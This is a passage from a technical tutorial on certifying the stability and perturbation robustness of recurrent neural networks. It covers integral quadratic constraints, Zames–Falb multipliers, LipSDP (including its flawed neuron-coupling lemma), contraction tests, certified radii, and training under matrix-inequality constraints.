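Each entry took about four or five seconds to compute. The slope constraints cannot prove stability beyond a strength of 1.087, because at that strength the loop is no longer stable for φ(v) = v, which also satisfies them. With a ReLU, the loop is stable at every strength. The outputs z are never negative and all the coefficients are positive, so past outputs can only lower v. Each new output is therefore no larger than what remains of the starting state's effect, which decays. A proof from the ReLU constraints has to reproduce this argument using products of outputs at different times, and longer blocks provide more of these products.

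However, lifting only links steps within the same block. With N = 2, it links steps 1 and 2, and steps 3 and 4, but not steps 2 and 3. A proof must therefore still cover a network that switches from ReLU(v) to min(v, 0) between blocks. This switching is harmless for the neuron with weight −2, since either function brings its state to zero within a block, but it can weaken the result for larger networks.

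A richer choice of V can make up for some of this. *Absolute Stability via Lifting and Interpolation* (Van Scoy and Lessard, 2022) combines lifting with Lyapunov functions that contain linear terms in function values as well as squares of the states. Without using IQCs, this method matched the best known results on a set of benchmark problems for slope-restricted functions.

### Storing past values

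Instead of cutting time into blocks, we can attach a memory to the activation functions. At each step, a filter outputs the vector q(t), which contains v and z at that step and at the N steps before it. The filter starts empty, so values from before the start count as zero. A dynamic IQC is an inequality on the running total of a quadratic form in this vector:

q(1)ᵀMq(1) + q(2)ᵀMq(2) + … + q(T)ᵀMq(T) ≥ 0

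N is the filter's horizon. If N = 0, the filter stores nothing and M can be an ordinary quadratic constraint. For larger N, the filter's windows overlap because it moves forward one step at a time, so they link every pair of consecutive steps.

The filter is itself a linear system, so it can go into the linear box. The dissipation proof then works as before, except that V now depends on the stored values as well as on the network's state. For the neuron with weight −2, it is enough to store the previous output p and take

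V = h² + 5(h − p)².

After one step, both the state and the stored output equal a, so the new value of V is a². To the change in V we add −2(a² + 2ah) = 0 and 4ap ≥ 0, which gives

−h² − (a + 2(h − p))² − (h − p)².

This is negative unless h, a and p are all zero. From a starting state of −1 with an empty filter, V falls from 6 to 4 to 0.

### Zames–Falb multipliers

For activation functions other than ReLU, the product of two outputs can be negative. What remains is that the same increasing function acts at every step. Suppose its slope lies between 0 and 1 and φ(0) = 0, and write g(t) = v(t) − z(t). The rearrangement inequality then applies to time steps just as it did to neurons, so no other pairing gives a larger total than pairing each z with the g from the same step. In particular, for every delay i,

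Σ z(t)g(t) ≥ Σ z(t)g(t−i)  and  Σ z(t)g(t) ≥ Σ z(t−i)g(t).

The delay leaves some values at one end unpaired. Since φ(0) = 0, we can add as many (0, 0) pairs as we need to make the re-pairing complete.

A Zames–Falb multiplier consists of the free weights on these inequalities and a weight on the sector inequality. For one neuron, it usually appears as a set of numbers mₖ, one for each delay k from −N to N. Every number except m₀ must be zero or negative, and the sum of all of them, including m₀, must be zero or positive. If φ is also odd, as tanh is, the numbers other than m₀ may have either sign as long as m₀ is at least the sum of their absolute values.

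When several neurons share one activation function, each mᵢ becomes a matrix Qᵢ that links every neuron to every neuron i steps earlier. Because a neuron at two different times counts as two neurons with the same function, the conditions are the same as for doubly hyperdominant matrices, except that the row and column sums run over all delays.

*Convex searches for discrete-time Zames–Falb multipliers* (Carrasco, Heath and colleagues, 2018) shows that a multiplier with finite memory can replace any multiplier with infinite memory if its horizon is long enough. The test is still incomplete, since Kharitenko proved that it fails for some stable systems.

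### Hard and soft constraints

A dynamic IQC is hard if the running total is non-negative at every finite time T. It is soft if only the total over an infinite run must be non-negative, for signals with finite energy. The dissipation proof requires a hard IQC because it adds up the inequalities to step T and then drops the constraint terms. Letting T go to infinity does not make a soft IQC sufficient, because a soft IQC applies only to signals with finite energy, and finite energy is part of what the proof has to establish.

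The same multiplier can give either kind, depending on how one writes it. Consider the inequality Σ z(t)(g(t) − g(t+1)) ≥ 0, which is acausal, meaning that it refers to a future value. A filter can store only past values. One remedy is to delay only the product that contains the future value, which gives (z(t) − z(t−1))g(t) at step t. Another is to delay the whole expression, which gives z(t−1)(g(t−1) − g(t)). For a tanh neuron whose input is 0.5, 2, 0.5 and then 0, the running totals are:

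| t | v(t) | z(t) | g(t) | Total of (z(t) − z(t−1))g(t) | Total of z(t−1)(g(t−1) − g(t)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.04 | 0.54 | −0.46 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Both totals end at 0.52. Delaying only one product gives a hard IQC. Its total falls slightly at step 3, so the inequality does not hold at every step separately, but the total never becomes negative. Delaying everything gives a soft IQC, whose total is −0.46 after two steps.

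Control theorists usually write a multiplier as a function of frequency and then factorise it into a filter and a matrix M. *Conditions for the equivalence between IQC and graph separation stability results* (2017) explains that every factorisation gives a soft IQC but only some give a hard one. *An Overview of Integral Quadratic Constraints for Delayed Nonlinear and Parameter-Varying Systems* (2015) states that a hard version always exists in continuous time if, at every frequency, the quadratic form is positive when only v is nonzero and negative when only z is nonzero.

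When a soft constraint has no hard version, or the hard version would be too conservative, a different argument is needed. *Reachability Analysis Using Dissipation Inequalities For Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2018) develops one for runs of finite length. Megretski and Rantzer's original theorem also applies to soft constraints and allows P to have negative eigenvalues, but it guarantees only input-output stability, whereas the dissipation proof also shows that the state tends to zero from every starting point.

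### More constraints for ReLU

For ReLU, the products of outputs z and gaps r = z − v that link neurons within a step are also non-negative across time steps:

zᵢ(t)zⱼ(t−k) ≥ 0,  rᵢ(t)rⱼ(t−k) ≥ 0,  zᵢ(t)rⱼ(t−k) ≥ 0,  rᵢ(t)zⱼ(t−k) ≥ 0

The equation zᵢ(t)rᵢ(t) = 0 and the conditions on the weights stay the same. Every product is non-negative at its own time step, so the running total is never negative and the IQC is hard.

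These products include every constraint that Zames–Falb multipliers give for ReLU. Since g = −r, the inequality Σ z(t)g(t) ≥ Σ z(t−i)g(t) reduces to Σ z(t−i)r(t) ≥ 0, which is a sum of products from the list. Even with a horizon of 1, the products rule out switching between ReLU(v) and min(v, 0) from one step to the next, unless an input is zero. At a step that uses min(v, 0), z and r are zero or negative, and for a nonzero input one of them is strictly negative. Multiplying it by the positive z or r from a neighbouring ReLU step would give a negative product, which the constraints forbid.

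In 2022, Grönqvist and Rantzer combined ReLU values from different times in soft constraints for continuous time. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete-Time Stability Analysis of ReLU Feedback Systems via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, derived hard constraints for a single ReLU in discrete time. In 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues extended these constraints to any number of neurons.

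For the single-ReLU loop above, the filter needed far fewer steps than lifting did. With the ReLU constraints, the largest provable feedback strengths were:

| Steps considered together | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.17 | 2.22 |
| Filter | 0.65 | 1.46 | 170 | 221 |

With slope constraints alone, the filter levelled off at 0.91, compared with 0.85 for lifting over four steps. The best earlier search for Zames–Falb multipliers reached the limit of 1.087. Vahedi Noori and colleagues also let P have negative eigenvalues, as the theorem for soft constraints does, but this hardly changed the results for slope constraints.

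The 2026 work compares the methods on a recurrent network with two neurons and four state variables. In the following table, a horizon of N means the filter stores N past steps and lifting uses blocks of N + 1 steps. The last column gives the average time to compute the bound for N = 3.

| Constraints | Method | N = 0 | N = 1 | N = 2 | N = 3 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | Lifting | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 | 0.50 s |
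| Slope | Filter | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 | 0.76 s |
| ReLU | Lifting | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 | 0.79 s |
| ReLU | Filter | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 | 1.34 s |

The filter matters more here than the choice of constraints. With slope constraints and one stored step, the filter gives a bound of 1.787 in 0.40 seconds, which is better than lifting does with ReLU constraints and blocks of four steps.

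The slope bound stops improving at 1.698 because it is exact for the class of functions it covers. If φ(v) = v, the network is linear and its gain, calculated directly, is 1.698, so no method that relies only on slopes between 0 and 1 can give a smaller bound. The ReLU bound of 1.136 is at most 14% too high. The output is the first neuron's activation, and one input feeds directly into that neuron, so a single pulse appears in the output at full size and the true gain is at least 1.

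Extending the filter's horizon cannot worsen the best possible bound, because the solver can give the new constraints zero weight. For lifting, adding two copies of a certificate for blocks of two steps gives a certificate for blocks of four, but this argument does not apply to blocks of three.

### The price of memory

With n neurons, the filter stores 2nN numbers, and each adds a row to P. For a network with 100 state variables, 100 neurons and a horizon of 3, P grows from 100 rows to 100 + 2 · 100 · 3 = 700, and the number of unknown entries in P grows from 5,050 to 245,350. Lifting keeps P the same size but links up to 400 activations at once, which requires many multipliers. The table below counts the unknowns for the ReLU constraints. Its last column applies if the constraints link each neuron only to itself, at the same or another time.

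| Method | Unknowns in P | Multipliers, all pairs of neurons | Multipliers, each neuron with itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 5,050 | 20,100 | 300 |
| Lifting, blocks of four | 5,050 | 320,400 | 3,600 |
| Filter, horizon 3 | 245,350 | 140,100 | 1,500 |

For a hundred neurons, both ways of linking time steps produce problems too large for a standard solver if the constraints cover all pairs of neurons. The filter version has about 385,000 unknowns, and the dense linear system the solver builds at each iteration would need about 1.2 terabytes. If each neuron is linked only to itself, lifting needs about 0.6 gigabytes, while the filter still needs about half a terabyte because of P. The filter gives much better bounds on tiny networks, but lifting with few links may be the only practical option at this size. Vahedi Noori and colleagues have not tested either method on networks this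 large.

An earlier experiment gives an idea of the computation needed at an intermediate size. In *Linear systems with neural network nonlinearities*, Pauli, Gramlich and colleagues (2021) analysed a car whose steering controller was a feed-forward network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons. The controller has no memory, but the car's state carries over between time steps, so together they form the same kind of feedback loop as an RNN. The researchers looked for the largest ellipsoid of starting states from which they could prove that the car returns to its intended course. They compared constraints on single steps with Zames–Falb multipliers that reach one step back and link each neuron only to itself.

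| Constraints | Unknowns | Size measure (smaller means a larger region) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | 98 | 3.842 | 0.88 s |
| Causal multipliers | 2,754 | 2.726 | 124 s |
| Causal and acausal multipliers | 9,442 | 2.696 | 2,095 s |

The size measure is the sum of 1/ℓ² over the ellipsoid's half-axes ℓ. Causal multipliers, which use only the inequalities that don't involve future values, reduced it by 29% but took about 140 times as long. Adding the acausal ones reduced it by another 1% and multiplied the time by a further 17. Almost all the additional unknowns were entries of P.

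Linking different neurons can help more than linking time steps. Pauli and colleagues also examined a controller for an inverted pendulum, with two layers of five tanh neurons and no biases. Linking each neuron only to its own past hardly enlarged the region, but linking different neurons as well enlarged it considerably. The set of links that takes the least computation may therefore miss most of the benefit, and which links matter depends on the network.

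All of these constraints describe a single run of a network, and they can fail for the difference between two runs. Suppose a ReLU receives inputs of 1 and then −1 in one run, and 0 and then −2 in another. The inputs differ by 1 at both steps, but the outputs differ by 1 at the first step and by 0 at the second. Grönqvist and Rantzer point out that the output difference is therefore not a function of the input difference, so the rearrangement argument no longer applies. If z and g now stand for the differences between the runs, the sum of (z(t) − z(t−1))g(t) over the two steps is −1, which violates the inequality. The inequalities for products of ReLU values also fail, because differences can have either sign. Only the slope inequality for each neuron at each step, among those Grönqvist and Rantzer collect, still holds for the difference between two runs.

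## Bounding how far a perturbed input can move the output

To bound the effect of a perturbation, we run the same network on two input sequences and follow the differences. Let δx(t) be the difference between the two inputs at step t, and define δh, δv, δz and δy in the same way. Subtracting the linear equations of one run from those of the other gives

δv(t) = W δh(t−1) + U δx(t),  δh(t) = δz(t),  δy(t) = C δh(t).

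The biases b and d are the same in both runs, so they cancel. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) studies pairs of runs partly for this reason. Biases can shift or remove the resting point of a feedback loop, and a gain bound measured from that point is then no longer meaningful.

The activation functions do not cancel, but if their slopes lie between 0 and 1, every neuron still satisfies the slope inequality

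δzᵢ(δvᵢ − δzᵢ) ≥ 0,

and this is enough for a bound.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest L for which |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for every pair of inputs. Any number at least that large is a Lipschitz bound. The perturbation bound γ for an RNN is a Lipschitz bound on the map from whole input sequences to whole output sequences. Control engineers call it a bound on the incremental gain.

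### A Lipschitz bound from a semidefinite program

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned the slope inequality into a semidefinite program called LipSDP. For a network with one hidden layer and no memory, y = Cφ(Ux + b) + d, the differences satisfy δv = Uδx and δy = Cδz. The aim is to show that |δy|² − L²|δx|² ≤ 0. As in the dissipation proof, we add a weighted sum of the constraints, 2δzᵀΛ(Uδx − δz) ≥ 0, and require that the total is never positive. The total is a quadratic form with this matrix:

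| | δx | δz |
|---|---|---|
| **δx** | −L²I | UᵀΛ |
| **δz** | ΛU | CᵀC − 2Λ |

If the matrix has no positive eigenvalues, L is a valid bound. The matrix is linear in both L² and Λ, so a solver can find the smallest L² that passes this test. With more layers, the vector δz contains the activations of every layer, and the matrix gains a block for each one.

The earlier example y = 10·ReLU(x − 1) − 10·ReLU(x − 1.1) has a small gain but a slope of 10 between 1 and 1.1. A crude Lipschitz bound multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, where the norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Here the norms are √2 and 10√2, so the crude bound is 20. With both multipliers equal to 100 and L = 10, the LipSDP total is

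100(δz₁ − δz₂)² − 100δx² + 200δz₁(δx − δz₁) + 200δz₂(δx − δz₂) = −100(δx − δz₁ − δz₂)².

The right side is never positive, so the output moves at most ten times as far as the input, and this bound is exact.

According to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), LipSDP gives the tightest Lipschitz bounds with a polynomial-time guarantee, but it scales much worse than multiplying norms. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) still lists semidefinite programming among the leading methods for computing Lipschitz bounds.

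### The links between neurons that do not hold for differences

The most accurate version of LipSDP also contained multipliers that link pairs of neurons. A lemma in the LipSDP paper took the slope inequality between two neurons, which holds within a single run, and extended it to differences between runs:

(δz₁ − δz₂)((δv₁ − δv₂) − (δz₁ − δz₂)) ≥ 0.

This inequality is false in general. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two ReLU neurons:

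| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input in the first run | 0 | 1 |
| Input in the second run | −1.5 | 0 |
| Input difference δv | 1.5 | 1 |
| Output difference δz | 0 | 1 |

The left side of the inequality is −1 · (0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (The paper prints −2 for twice this quantity, which should be −3, but only the sign matters.)

Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, confirm and explain the error. When a neuron's input changes from v to v + δv, its output changes by φ(v + δv) − φ(v). This change depends on v as well as δv, and v usually differs from neuron to neuron. Two neurons with the same φ therefore usually map input changes to output changes differently.

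The consequences for the bound can be drastic. The other counterexample from Pauli and colleagues is a network with two tanh neurons that simplifies to

y = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

Between −π/2 and π/2, the network stays within 0.085 of the cosine, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons receive the same input apart from their biases, so δv₁ = δv₂ and the false inequality reduces to −(δz₁ − δz₂)² ≥ 0, which forces δz₁ = δz₂. Since the output is the difference between the two neurons plus a constant, the program wrongly concludes that the output never changes and accepts every positive L, however small. The steep ReLU example has the same structure, so the faulty version would accept any positive L there too, although the true constant is 10.

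Keeping Λ diagonal, with one non-negative weight per neuron and no links between neurons, corrects the error. The two simpler versions of LipSDP already use a diagonal Λ, so they remain valid. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the links gave values almost equal to a lower bound on the true constant. That closeness is no longer evidence of accuracy, because a program with a false constraint can return a number below the true constant.

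The error does not affect DeepSDP, in which Fazlyab and colleagues linked neurons within a single run to bound a network's outputs. But people who implement LipSDP from the literature can still repeat the error. The 2026 review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, for example, cites the original lemma for the set of permitted multipliers.

The two-step ReLU example showed that links across time can fail for differences. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* (2025) makes the same point about dynamic multipliers. The complete set of ReLU constraints for differences includes valid links between neurons, but its 4ⁿ conditions are too many for a network of ordinary size, so the diagonal form is the remaining option.

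### The corrected program on an unrolled RNN

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, Hamelbeck and Schiffer apply the diagonal form to an RNN unrolled for N steps. Their method, RNN-SDP, gives every neuron a separate multiplier at every step. It perturbs the starting state along with the inputs and bounds the change in the last output:

|δy(N)|² ≤ L² (|δh(0)|² + |δx(1)|² + … + |δx(N)|²)

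The starting state matters in model predictive control, where a controller uses a model of the machine to plan its next moves and keeps restarting that model from new state estimates. Because the restarts are so frequent, an error in an estimate never has time to fade.

Each program covers one sequence length, so guaranteeing every output up to step N takes N programs. Hamelbeck and Schiffer chose to bound single outputs because they were concerned that a ratio for the whole sequence would understate the sensitivity. However, the Lipschitz constant for the whole output sequence is never smaller than the constant for a single output, because it covers the worst perturbation, including those that leave later inputs unchanged. In their example, the inputs differ by 4 and then 3, and the outputs by 5 and then 0. The ratio for the whole sequence is 1, while the first output moved by 5/4 of the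 perturbation that could have affected it. If only the first input were perturbed, the first output would still move by 5, and the ratio for the whole sequence would be at least 5/4.

They tested the method on 100 tanh networks that predict the water levels in three connected tanks from the inflows. The data were 1,000 simulated sequences of 100 steps, with 30% held out for validation. For each length from 1 to 100, they compared the certified bound with the largest ratio found by a gradient search over both the inputs and the perturbation, run from five random starting points. Because the search finds actual pairs of runs, its result is a lower bound on the true constant.

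For sequences of length 1, the certified bound was on average less than 1% above the gradient search's estimate. The gap widened for longer sequences and levelled off at about 30%. The true constant lies between the two values, so the certified bound is at most about 30% too high on average. Hamelbeck and Schiffer attribute most of the gap to approximation errors that build up over the steps, not to a weak search. Testing ten million random pairs gave a much lower estimate than the gradient search, especially for long sequences, and would have made the networks look safer than they are.

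Both the bound and the search result fell over roughly the first ten steps and then stayed level. At length 1, a perturbation of the starting state reaches the output almost directly, but its effect fades over later steps. In the worst cases the search found for 100 steps, the two input sequences were identical at first and differed only near the end.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer limited the network's inputs to between −1 and 1, used interval propagation to find the range of each neuron's input, and tightened the slope limits to match. This lowered the bounds by only 1.1% on average, because tanh is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1. If a neuron's range includes zero, the upper slope limit stays at 1 and only the lower one improves.

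These results come from networks that training had already made stable. A penalty applied whenever the norm of W exceeded 1, and training ended only once the norm was below 1. Since tanh never increases a distance, such a network satisfies

|δh(t)| ≤ ‖W‖ |δh(t−1)| + ‖U‖ |δx(t)|,

where ‖W‖ and ‖U‖ are the norms. Differences in the state therefore shrink at every step unless the inputs renew them, and a finite bound for all lengths existed before the solver ran. The 30% describes how close the method comes on networks of this kind. For an RNN trained without the penalty, the gap could be larger, or there might be no finite bound for all lengths.

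### One bound for every length

The dissipation proof also gives a perturbation bound that doesn't depend on the number of steps. With diagonal multipliers, the proof uses only the linear equations and the inequality 2zᵀΛ(v − z) ≥ 0, and the differences between two runs satisfy both if the activation slopes lie between 0 and 1. Any P, Λ and γ that pass the gain test therefore also prove the perturbation bound with the same γ, whether or not the network has biases. For the ReLU neuron with a recurrent weight of ½, the certificate with γ = 2 shows that the difference between two output sequences has at most four times the energy of the difference between the inputs. The tutorial *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) writes the proof directly in terms of differences. The smaller gain bounds obtained by linking neurons or time steps do not apply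 to differences between runs.

If the two runs start from different states, the proof adds the term V(δh(0)) to the right side. Wang and colleagues' definition of incremental gain allows such a term, provided it is zero when the starting states are equal.

For a classifier that reads a sequence and then answers, only the last output matters. We can bound it more tightly by removing CᵀC from the matrix in the dissipation proof and requiring instead that P − CᵀC has no negative eigenvalues. The first change gives V(δh(t)) ≤ V(δh(t−1)) + γ²|δx(t)|², and the second gives |δy(t)|² ≤ V(δh(t)). Adding up the steps yields

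|δy(T)|² ≤ V(δh(0)) + γ² (|δx(1)|² + … + |δx(T)|²)

for every T. For the neuron with weight ½, the smallest γ is √(4/3), or about 1.15, compared with 2 for the whole output sequence. This is exact for long runs, because with positive inputs the neuron is linear and its last output is x(T) + ½x(T−1) + ¼x(T−2) + ….

With equal starting states, the unrolled program's bound at any given length is at least as tight as this one, because adding up copies of the certificate gives a valid solution to the unrolled program. It can be tighter because its multipliers may differ from step to step. However, the unrolled program is also larger. For 100 neurons, three inputs and 100 steps, the matrix in RNN-SDP has 300 + 10,100 = 10,400 rows, while the matrix that covers every length has 203.

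When the loop contains a deep network, such as a controller with many layers, even the second matrix becomes large, because it has a row for every neuron in every layer. A small-gain test takes less computation. It replaces the network with its Lipschitz bound and checks that a difference shrinks on its way around the loop, but it ignores how the network and the machine interact. Wang and colleagues combine the two approaches by compressing the layers into a condition whose size depends only on the widths of the last two, while retaining part of the interaction. A plain RNN has only one layer of activations, so it has no depth to compress.

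Some systems tolerate noise even though they have no finite incremental gain. *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* describes a weaker property for loops whose other inputs are constant, under which low-power noise causes only low-power changes in the output. That may be enough for a machine held at a fixed setting, but adversarial robustness requires a guarantee for any two input sequences, which this property does not provide.

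### Contraction

A network is contracting if any two runs with the same inputs approach each other at a geometric rate, whatever their starting states. With δx = 0, the perturbation proof reduces to a test for this. In *Contracting Neural Networks* (2026) and its longer successor, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026), Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues derive such tests for two types of recurrent network, in discrete and continuous time. For the plain RNN with slopes between 0 and 1, the following matrix must have no positive eigenvalues:

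| | δh | δz |
|---|---|---|
| **δh** | −ρ²P | WᵀΛ |
| **δz** | ΛW | P − 2Λ |

This is the earlier test for the speed of decay, applied to the difference between the runs. If it succeeds for some ρ below 1, the distance between the runs, measured by √V, is multiplied by at most ρ at every step.

This test accepts more networks than the condition that the norm of W is below 1. For example, a two-neuron network whose W has rows (0.9, 0.9) and (−0.9, −0.9) has norm 1.8, so a single step can almost double the Euclidean distance between two states. The test still succeeds with ρ ≈ 0.95 when P has rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1) and both multipliers are 1, so every pair of runs with the same inputs converges. This P gives little weight to differences of the form (1, −1) and much more to those of the form (1, 1). W maps differences of the form (1, 1) to the form (1, −1), and maps those of the form (1,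 −1) to zero.

The lower slope limit of 0 is essential here. Some published tests use only the fact that an activation function never increases distances, which allows slopes from −1 to 1. Under those limits, the first neuron could return its input unchanged and the second could reverse the sign of its input. Starting from equal values, both states would then grow by a factor of 1.8 at every step. Gokhale and colleagues prove that every W that passes the test for slopes between −1 and 1 also passes the test for slopes between 0 and 1. If the entries 0.9 and −0.9 are replaced by a and −a, the first test requires a < 0.5, while the second requires only a < 1.

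To see what contraction implies for perturbed inputs, change the state and the input one after the other. Changing the state while keeping the input fixed produces a difference that is smaller by the factor ρ. Changing the input then moves the new state by at most ‖U‖|δx|, because no slope exceeds 1. If p and q are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of P and both runs start from the same state, the result is

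|δy(T)| ≤ g (|δx(T)| + ρ|δx(T−1)| + ρ²|δx(T−2)| + …),  where g = ‖C‖ ‖U‖ √(q/p).

A perturbation k steps before the end counts ρᵏ times as much as one at the last step. The factor √(q/p) comes from converting between √V and ordinary length, and it can make the bound loose. In the two-neuron example, the factor is √19, or about 4.4.

Engineers can also build such a guarantee into the network from the start, as in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020).

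### From a bound to a certified radius

A classifier produces one score per class and chooses the class with the highest. The margin M is the lead of that score over the runner-up. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, show that a perturbation cannot change the chosen class if its length is below

M / (√2 L).

The √2 appears because the lead is the difference between two scores. If the output vector moves by a distance r, the lead shrinks by at most √2 r, which happens when the higher score falls by r/√2 and the lower one rises by r/√2. These are the scores before any final softmax layer turns them into probabilities.

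For an RNN that answers at the end of a sequence, L bounds the change in the last output relative to the length of the perturbation, measured over all the steps together. If the margin is 1.2 and L = 3, the certified radius for the whole sequence is 1.2/(√2 · 3) ≈ 0.283. Perturbing 100 steps by the same amount gives a total length √100 = 10 times that amount, so the guarantee covers only 0.028 per step. At 10,000 steps, it covers 0.0028 per step.

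This decline is not always real. A Lipschitz bound on the whole sequence limits the total perturbation, and it has to allow for an adversary who spends all of it on the last few steps, where it does the most damage. If each step has its own limit ε instead, contraction gives a bound that does not depend on the length. The series 1 + ρ + ρ² + … never exceeds 1/(1 − ρ), so

|δy(T)| ≤ gε/(1 − ρ) for every T.

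With g = 1.8 and ρ = 0.8, the right side is 9ε. The same two numbers also give L = g/√(1 − ρ²) = 3, so the two guarantees can describe one network. The largest certified perturbation per step at a margin of 1.2 is then:

| Perturbed steps | From L = 3 | From the contraction rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.141 | 0.094 |
| 9 | 0.094 | 0.094 |
| 100 | 0.028 | 0.094 |
| 10,000 | 0.0028 | 0.094 |

Both columns are valid, so one can use the larger value in each row. If the adversary may change only one step, the certified radius is 0.47 for the last step and 4.4 for a step ten places earlier. (The network tolerates such a large early change because it has almost forgotten that step by the end, which is a drawback if the task depends on it.)

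The conversion loses some precision because it treats all pairs of classes alike. Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that bounds the part of the network before the last layer and multiplies that bound by the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. In the semidefinite program, replacing C with that difference bounds the lead of one class over another directly, without the √2. This takes one program per pair of classes, but the results apply to every input.

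Such a radius can be much smaller than the perturbation a network actually tolerates. Tsuzuku and colleagues split this gap into three factors for an ordinarily trained image classifier. Their Lipschitz bound, which they calculated layer by layer, was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere. Using one constant for all inputs instead of the slope near each image added a further factor of 1.13, and the smallest perturbation that an attack found was 1.82 times what the local slope implied. The last two factors are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest point. Still, almost all of the gap came from the looseness of the Lipschitz bound, which a semidefinite program can reduce.

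## Training networks that satisfy the inequalities

The methods so far take a trained network and search for a certificate. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy on the training data, so there is little reason to expect that a certificate exists. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021), in *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, point out that a trained model with feedback can be unstable even when the system that produced its data is stable. If the search fails, the engineer may not know whether the network is unstable or the stability test is too conservative, or which weights to change.

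An alternative is to require the LMI during training, but the problem is then no longer convex. The matrix in the contraction test contains ΛW, which becomes a product of two unknowns once the weights W can change.

An optimiser that moves in a straight line between two certified networks can pass through unstable ones. In a two-neuron ReLU network whose weight matrix W has rows (0, 4) and (0, 0), the second neuron feeds the first and nothing feeds the second, so any difference between two runs with the same inputs disappears after two steps. The same is true if the rows are (0, 0) and (4, 0). But the average of the two matrices has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), and with these weights two positive states double at every step.

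For a plain RNN, replacing the product ΛW with a new variable S solves this problem. Gokhale and colleagues show that the test is linear in P, Λ and S, and W can be recovered as Λ⁻¹S. In the example, both networks pass with ρ = ½, the first with P = Λ = diag(1, 64) and the second with P = Λ = diag(64, 1). Averaging P, Λ and S instead of the weights gives a network that also passes, with two nonzero weights of 2/32.5, or about 0.06.

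Training is still not easy after this renaming, because the loss is not convex and the optimiser has to keep a matrix inequality satisfied over thousands of small steps. If the network also controls a machine, its weights appear in products with P that the renaming does not remove.

### Penalties and projections

The simplest approach is to repeat ordinary training until the network passes the test. Calafiore and El Ghaoui train a memoryless controller in simulation, fix its weights and solve the LMI. If the solver fails, they retrain with a penalty on the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that the LMI requires to be negative semidefinite, occasionally recomputing P and Λ. They accept a controller only after a separate check succeeds. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on how the training went, but the loop may never produce a controller that passes.

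Gu and colleagues instead enforced the inequality after every update. Their recurrent controllers see only some of the machine's state variables and learn by policy gradient, a form of reinforcement learning that adjusts the weights in the direction that seems to increase a reward. To obtain a convex condition, they changed variables in three steps:

1. After moving the middle line of each sector into the linear box, they rescaled the remainder to the sector [−1, 1]. The constraint becomes vᵀΛv − zᵀΛz ≥ 0, which has no products of v and z.
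2. They rewrote the stability condition as a larger matrix in which the transformed weights appear linearly. This matrix contains P and Λ as well as their inverses.
3. They took the inverses as the unknowns and replaced the remaining P and Λ with linear approximations based on the previous solution.

The third step is easiest to see with single numbers. If q = 1/p is the unknown and p̄ is the previous value of p, then

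1/q ≥ 2p̄ − p̄²q,

because the difference between the two sides is (1 − p̄q)²/q. The right side is linear in q and never too large, so the new condition is sound. It is exact at q = 1/p̄ and becomes stricter further away. With p̄ = 1 and q = 1.5, for example, it uses 0.5 in place of the true 0.67. At q = 2 it uses 0, so p cannot fall by more than half in one update.

Each round of training takes a policy gradient step, then projects the result by solving a semidefinite program for the closest weights and certificate that satisfy the condition. The previous solution always satisfies the next condition, so once the first projection succeeds, the later ones have a solution too.

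Gu and colleagues tested this on six control tasks, including balancing pendulums, steering a car and regulating the frequency of a power grid with 39 nodes. The projected controllers reached a high reward within the first few projections and brought the system to rest in every task. Without projection, policy gradient left some starting states unstable in every task except car steering, where the car is stable without a controller. In these tests, the guarantee did not reduce performance. But the comparison is uneven because the projection used a model of the system, while ordinary policy gradient learned from trials alone.

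Gu and colleagues required the certified bound on the state to shrink by 2% per step for the cart with a pole, the two-link pendulum and the car. For the simple pendulum, they did not require the bound to shrink (ρ = 1), so their theorem guarantees only that the state stays within a fixed multiple of its starting size.

Most of these controllers had 16 neurons and 16 state variables. Computing time grows as steeply with size for the projection as for the semidefinite programs that check a finished network, but the deployed controller needs no extra computation.

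Junnarkar, Yin and colleagues removed the approximation for linear machines in *Synthesis of Stabilizing Recurrent Equilibrium Network Controllers* (2022). They used blocks of P and P⁻¹ as unknowns, along with certain products of these blocks and the weights. The new condition is convex and equivalent to the original one, so the only remaining conservatism comes from the sector constraints and the quadratic V. Each update still requires solving a semidefinite program.

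### Weights built from free numbers

Another approach is to write the weights as functions of other numbers, chosen so that the inequality always holds. It starts from the form of the network in *A Convex Parameterization of Robust Recurrent Neural Networks*, whose networks are known as robust RNNs. With one state, one neuron and no input, this form is

e h(t) = f h(t−1) + b z(t),  λ v(t) = g h(t−1),  z(t) = φ(v(t)).

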